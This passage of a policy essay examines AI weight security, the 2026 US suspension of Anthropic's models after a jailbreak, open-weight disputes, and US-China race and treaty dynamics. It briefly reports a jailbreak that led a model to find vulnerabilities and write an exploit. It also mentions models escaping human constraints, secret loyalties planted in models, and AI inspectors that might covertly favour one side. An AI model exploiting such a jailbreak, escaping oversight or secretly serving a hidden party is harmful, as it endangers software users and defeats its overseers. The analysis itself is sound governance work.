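Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable's safeguards.

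Researchers at Amazon, whose cloud business was a Glasswing partner, found the jailbreak. It made Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could do the same. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the government had published no evidence to contradict its account.

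The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored access the next day. It had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. It also promised officials expanded early access to new models, staff to help with testing and a significant allocation of computing power. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick described the two weeks of work as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, a much broader aim than fixing one jailbreak.

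Besides restricting Anthropic's models, the US government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

### Who gained power

In April a private company decided which organisations could use the most capable hacking tool available, and many of those it chose were already among the largest in their industries. In June the government showed that it could take a model used by hundreds of millions of people off the market in one evening. Both events fit the critics' account, although neither involved a merger of labs.

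The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), an article from an American foreign policy think tank, argues that such limits give control to a few companies and agencies while drawing money and attention away from fixing vulnerable software. It adds that restrictions would gain little time because open models are only months behind the frontier. The article accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. It wrongly describes the June order's new cybersecurity "clearinghouse" as a body for screening models, when its job is to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

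Hurel objects that nobody outside can see the criteria for tiered access or appeal against them, though she does not object to tiered access as such. She contrasts the classified American threshold with the European Union's AI Office, which can evaluate models under a published law. She also expects allies that lost access overnight to build their own models or turn to open ones, many of them Chinese. If she is right, restrictions that officials justify as protecting America's lead could reduce American influence.

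Leicht sees a ratchet in which an alarming event leads officials to overreach, they retreat after protests, and some of the new control remains. The Fable episode partly fits this pattern. The export controls lasted 18 days, but the government obtained promises of earlier and deeper access. Leicht thinks no sensible developer will now release a frontier model without asking the government first, even though the June order is voluntary.

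Access has widened since April. Fable 5.1 was generally available by September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners. In October Anthropic opened a three-tier programme through which security professionals can apply for advanced cyber capabilities. But the government also had more say over the models' release than it did in April.

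### From theft protection to restricted access

Project Glasswing and the export controls limited who could use a model, and Fable's safeguards limited what users could do with it. None of these measures protected weights from theft. The Amazon researchers found their jailbreak through ordinary use, so perfect weight security would not have prevented the June order. The episode is good evidence that access restrictions can concentrate power, but it provides little evidence about whether guarding weights does.

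Leicht imagines officials asking whether people will strip the safeguards from an open model, whether rivals will distil a closed one, whether customers will jailbreak it, and whether someone will steal it from a badly guarded data centre. Companies can only answer that each event is unlikely or would take time, and he doubts this will satisfy an intelligence official. He expects each worry to produce another rule, until companies need permission to host models, release them or export their weights.

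In this account, fear of theft is one of several pressures on the state to take control of AI labs. Better security might ease that pressure by giving officials more confidence in a lab's defences.

Preventing distillation affects access more directly than protecting weights does, because it means limiting how people use the model. When Fable first came out, Anthropic sent requests that looked like distillation to a weaker model without telling users. The Stimson Center recounts that AI researchers objected, and on 11 June the company apologised and made the switch visible. The measure restricted legitimate users, though it was meant to protect the model's capabilities rather than its weights.

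### The dispute over open-weight models

In July the argument turned to open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that one of them, China's Kimi K3, had come close to American frontier performance. Some American officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and 21 other companies and organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (NVIDIA, 2026).

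*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open models let many organisations build on advanced AI without depending on one supplier, and let more people look for faults. It warns that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure and leave critical technology "in the hands of a few providers". The signatories acknowledge that a developer cannot recall weights after publishing them. They also want the law to deal with unlawful copying of closed models without sweeping restrictions on distillation. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, according to Microsoft's updated copy.

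Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement Anthropic published on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than America's and gain permanent military superiority. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent this, because the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army and security services.

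He asked instead for tighter control of chip exports, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, but he did not agree that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that in biology an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years.

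Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and the export controls Amodei wants would limit its sales to China. Microsoft rents out computers to run the models on. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so free alternatives compete with it and a crackdown on distillation would protect its business. Amodei wrote that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. Commercial interest does not explain every position, though. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Google and OpenAI signed despite offering mostly closed models.

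The two sides disagreed about which models developers should be free to publish, and either position is compatible with strong protection for unpublished weights. Forethought suggests that a government could combine protection with competition by requiring the leading developer to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. This would keep the developer from getting too far ahead while its best model stayed protected.

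### When weak security concentrates power

Poor security can also help someone seize power. Arnold warns that China could reach advanced AGI first, on its own or through espionage and sabotage, and gain a strategic monopoly on global power. Americans would have even less control over a foreign monopoly than over a domestic one. Theft alone might not produce this result, because the United States would still have its own copy of the model. To get ahead, China would also have to sabotage American systems or make faster use of what it stole.

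The danger from insiders challenges the critics more directly. An executive or official who secretly copied a model, removed its safeguards and ran it on unmonitored chips would have the unchecked power that critics fear. Brundage's rule that several people must approve any movement of weights would obstruct that person as well as a foreign spy. Similar controls on who may alter a model would make it harder to plant secret loyalties in it. In these cases weight security spreads power, provided that the rules also apply to the people at the top. It offers less protection against leaders who already have authority over a model, because they can misuse the model without stealing it.

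Arnold has written extensively about the harms of excessive government secrecy, yet he supports strict protection. He believes making labs disclose their safety tests cannot stop a determined intelligence service. He proposes minimal disclosure rules for low-risk models. Intermediate-risk models would face mandatory transparency and safety evaluations, but the law would keep sensitive assets such as weights secret. For high-risk models, he wants government-audited data centres, security clearances for staff, and a classification system that treats both the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. He thinks this may be possible without a full Manhattan-style project.

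His plan limits secrecy to the models whose theft would do the most harm, but these are also the models whose owners most need oversight. He does not explain how outsiders would discover abuses in a lab whose models and methods were state secrets. Some of Leicht's proposals could help: stronger protection for whistleblowers, independent evaluators with a role set out in law, and an investigative body with the power to demand evidence after an incident. Leicht admits that none of them would stop a government determined to take control.

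## Whether China is racing, and what cooperation would look like

Arnold and Aschenbrenner both warn that China could reach AGI first. The warning is most urgent if the Chinese government is trying to get there first. If it isn't, an American crash programme could start the race its supporters want to win.

### Checking the commission's evidence

On the day the USCC's report came out, commissioner Jacob Helberg claimed that China was racing towards AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the report for evidence of this and found none. The report has 793 pages and 344 endnotes, but it mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Helberg did not reply to Lovely's request for comment.

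Lovely also found basic errors. The report refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and describes OpenAI, a company, as a model. Its definition of AGI covers systems "as good as or better than" people, but also requires them to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

The commission may be right about China despite getting product names wrong, so those errors matter less than the missing evidence of a Chinese AGI programme. Its job is to monitor China, so it had every reason to publish any good public evidence. It may have had classified evidence that it could not publish.

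The best-known Chinese document from before the report is the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which aims for world leadership by 2030. Its target of 1 trillion yuan for the AI industry looks like an ordinary industrial goal because, as Lovely points out, it was only slightly above market forecasts.

### Who promotes the idea of a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, goes further than Lovely. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), he concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper he wrote with three co-authors, traces how technology companies used the story.

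One of those co-authors gives examples in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Transformer article based on the paper. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian bill on safety testing would let China take the lead. China appears more than 30 times in OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, including in every policy proposal.

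These companies had money at stake, which is a reason to check their claims but doesn't make them false. The article's evidence about Chinese policy is more useful. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. In the five-year plan it released in March 2026, Beijing promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. China's main economic planning body compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project would require.

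Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that all the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with little or no connection to the army. He thinks American policy is creating the danger it is supposed to prevent, because Beijing might move against Taiwan if it believed that American companies were close to AGI and were getting there with chips made in Taiwan. He adds that global safety rules cannot work without China.

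Triolo mainly criticizes chip export controls, so his argument applies only indirectly to guarding weights. His claim about civilian companies is also less reassuring than it sounds, because an army can use the models they build.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more cautious in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They find it "far from clear" that the US and China are racing, since neither has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips, which a government determined to win would be unlikely to do. But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way.

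### Signs of Chinese ambition

However, some evidence supports the view that China is a serious competitor, though it doesn't show that the state is directing a sprint to superintelligence. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. Transformer reports that they have far less money than their US rivals: Zhipu raised about $2 billion in its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. Even so, China's best open-weight model was only about three months behind the frontier in December 2026.

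Linwei Ding's theft of Google's chip secrets and the large-scale distillation that Congress describes are also ambiguous evidence that China is racing. A country would steal such technology to win a race to superintelligence or to catch up in a valuable industry. Either motive is a good reason to guard weights, so the case for security does not depend on proving that China is racing, though the case for a Manhattan-style project does.

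Chinese companies often publish their models' weights, which supports the sceptics' case. According to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, Chinese models made up 41 per cent of a year's downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. A government that expected those models to decide the balance of power would probably keep them secret. But the Chinese government could still be training a better model in private, as Amodei fears.

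In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay supports the case for cooperation because it suggests that influential people in Beijing share the fear on which an agreement would rest. It also weakens the claim that China sees AI as just another general-purpose technology, like electricity. But someone who believes in an intelligence explosion has reason to avoid coming second as well as to prevent the explosion.

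Part of the disagreement is about the word "race". In a paper for the Hoover Institution, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. He and the sceptics could agree that the competition is intense. The public evidence supports that, but it doesn't show that China has a crash programme for superintelligence. China could be hiding one, but if a project of that size would be easy to detect, the lack of visible signs is real evidence against it.

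### The trust dilemma

If China is not yet committed to a race, what it does next may depend on what it expects the United States to do. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. They illustrate it with the invented values in the table, which show how good each combination of choices is for one country.

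| | The other country restrains itself | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| This country restrains itself | 10 | 0 |
| This country races | 2 | 1 |

(The table in their paper fits their text only if the column player's payoff is read first.)

Racing alone is worth only 2 because the winner would still risk war, loss of control over its superintelligence, and a seizure of power at home. If a country expects the other to show restraint, it does best to do the same, since mutual restraint is worth 10. It does better to race if it expects the other to race, because mutual racing is worth 1 and restraint alone is worth 0. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable because neither country gains by changing course alone.

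Suppose one country thinks the other will restrain itself with probability *p*. Restraint is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is better when *p* is more than one-ninth, or about 11 per cent.

That very low threshold depends on the payoffs in the table. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a country would need to think the other was more likely than not to hold back before doing so itself. The threshold also depends on how bad it is to be left behind, and the table makes restraining alone only one point worse than both countries racing. If restraining alone were worth −10, the threshold would rise to about 58 per cent, even with racing alone still worth 2.

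According to the earlier incentive argument, better weight security makes racing alone more valuable and being left behind worse, so an agreement can require more trust. This effect is small if the main dangers of racing are war and loss of control, because those dangers remain even when the weights are secure.

### The danger of breakout

If racing alone were worth more than 10, each country would do better by racing, whatever the other did. The trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race even though both would prefer mutual restraint. Aschenbrenner in effect makes this point when he objects that breaking out of a treaty would be too tempting. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, also stress how much AI could amplify a state's power.

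Aschenbrenner would rather have the United States build a lead and then negotiate a safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes both that China would not start a war to stop the project and that the United States could afterwards intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable harm. They also doubt that the Trump administration cares enough about safety to use a lead for that purpose.

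Katzke and Futerman do not think a treaty needs perfect verification. In one of their examples, the United States believes that building a superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. A government that put its own survival first would build it. But an agreement that cut the chance of China doing so from 20 to 5 per cent would reverse that decision, even though some risk of cheating remained.

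They expect cheating to be as hard to hide as an American project would be, since satellites can see large data centres. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring features in the chips could provide further checks. They concede that detecting cheating would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed far less computing power. Rendall and colleagues think that better algorithms will probably make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run. A treaty that relied on counting data centres might therefore provide only a temporary delay.

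The reply to Aschenbrenner is strongest if racing is as dangerous as Katzke and Futerman believe. Two governments could agree on every fact about satellites and chips and still disagree about whether to race, because one is more confident that it can control the AI it builds. Verification would let each government see what the other was doing, but it would not make a confident government more afraid of losing control of its own AI.

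### What inspectors need to see

Even countries that want an agreement may refuse the inspections it requires. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman blame a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors must see enough to confirm that a country is keeping its promise, but if they see too much, they can help its rival attack or copy it. When no level of inspection satisfies both conditions, the countries may prefer to pay for an arms race.

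Katzke and Futerman combine this with later work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that arms control is easiest when inspectors can tell military from civilian uses and when the technology is not integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, since it would look different from most civilian AI and nothing would depend on it until it was finished. They suggest keeping its training clusters away from the computers that run military AI, so that an inspection of one would not expose the other.

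That separation may be harder than they expect. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that several of the world's most powerful companies are already funding projects to build superintelligence. If the companies that sell chatbots are also trying to build superintelligence, inspectors would have to distinguish a forbidden training run from one for the next commercial product.

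Weight security can make this problem worse or better. A lab that treats everything about its models as a state secret cannot admit foreign inspectors. But a lab that keeps its weights in something like Brundage's vault could let inspectors count chips, measure power use and check the size of training runs without giving them a chance to copy a model. Poor security would make inspection more dangerous, because any visitor might steal the weights. Protecting a few secrets very well is therefore more compatible with a treaty than Aschenbrenner's plan to seal off whole research programmes.

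Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could eventually do the inspecting, though they call the idea speculative. An AI could examine a site's code and commands and report only whether the site was keeping to the agreement, while a human inspector might remember or leak what they saw. Each government would have to trust that the system did not secretly favor the other.

### Deterrence without secrecy

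Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject both a Manhattan-style project and a voluntary moratorium. They expect a moratorium to fail because armies want the capabilities it would forbid, and each side would suspect the other of secret work. They argue that a Manhattan-style project would provoke China to intervene, as do Katzke and Futerman. Two of the three have promoted the idea of a contest with China. In January 2025 Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", and Schmidt had chaired a national commission that warned in 2021 of China's progress.

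"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes relying on the threat of sabotage, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that feared a rival's bid for dominance could first spy on the project, then steal its weights or quietly corrupt its training, then attack data centres and power plants through their software, and finally bomb them. Knowing this, no state would attempt such a bid. To keep the threat from causing a war by accident, governments would explain in advance what they would do at each stage, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from everyday AI services.

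They therefore want labs to stop terrorists and disloyal employees from stealing weights, but consider security against a superpower implausible. They argue that it could take years, would drive out the Chinese nationals who make up more than a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies, and would make rivals more likely to suspect a bid for dominance. On RAND's scale, their aim is closer to SL3 than SL5. They think publishing the weights of a model able to help build weapons of mass destruction may be far more dangerous than losing them to a rival superpower, because anyone could use published weights.

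The threat of sabotage may not be credible. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, although they think an obvious intelligence explosion could change that. The threat also works only if each side knows roughly how far the other has got, so very strong secrecy would undermine it.

Accepting theft by a superpower creates another problem, because keeping a dangerous model from terrorists then depends on the security of every country that has a copy. If China stole an American model and stored it carelessly, a terrorist group could steal it from China.

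Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, has less faith that the spread of AI can be stopped. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she argues that dangerous capabilities will eventually spread, and favours preparing society for the misuse of AI. Security can support this approach by delaying the spread, though the delay is worth little unless defenders use it. If criminals have to wait some months for an open-weight model to match a guarded one, defenders can fix software or stock up on vaccines in that time.

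### The talks of 2026

The two governments have started to discuss these dangers, agreeing at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to hold a new round of talks on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former officials expected the talks to give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. The first session took place in September as part of wider trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

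Xi Jinping made a state visit to the United States later that month. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed at the end of the visit to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

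The presidents met again in Shenzhen that month. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. None of this commits either country to slow down, so there is no restraint to verify yet. The talks could still reduce the risk that one government mistakes an accident for an attack, and they give each government a better idea of what the other fears.

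The public accounts of the talks do not mention a joint standard for protecting weights, though there are precedents for one. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues cite this as a model for sharing research on AI safety. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear material, and Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to similarly encourage China to guard its AI chips. They also propose an international ban on publishing the weights of models that match expert virologists.

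The same reasoning could apply to unpublished weights, since neither government wants terrorists to have them. But a defence against terrorists may also keep out spies, so by cooperating, each government might help block its own intelligence services. A more modest step would be to warn each other when a criminal group steals a dangerous model. The new channel could carry such a warning, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.
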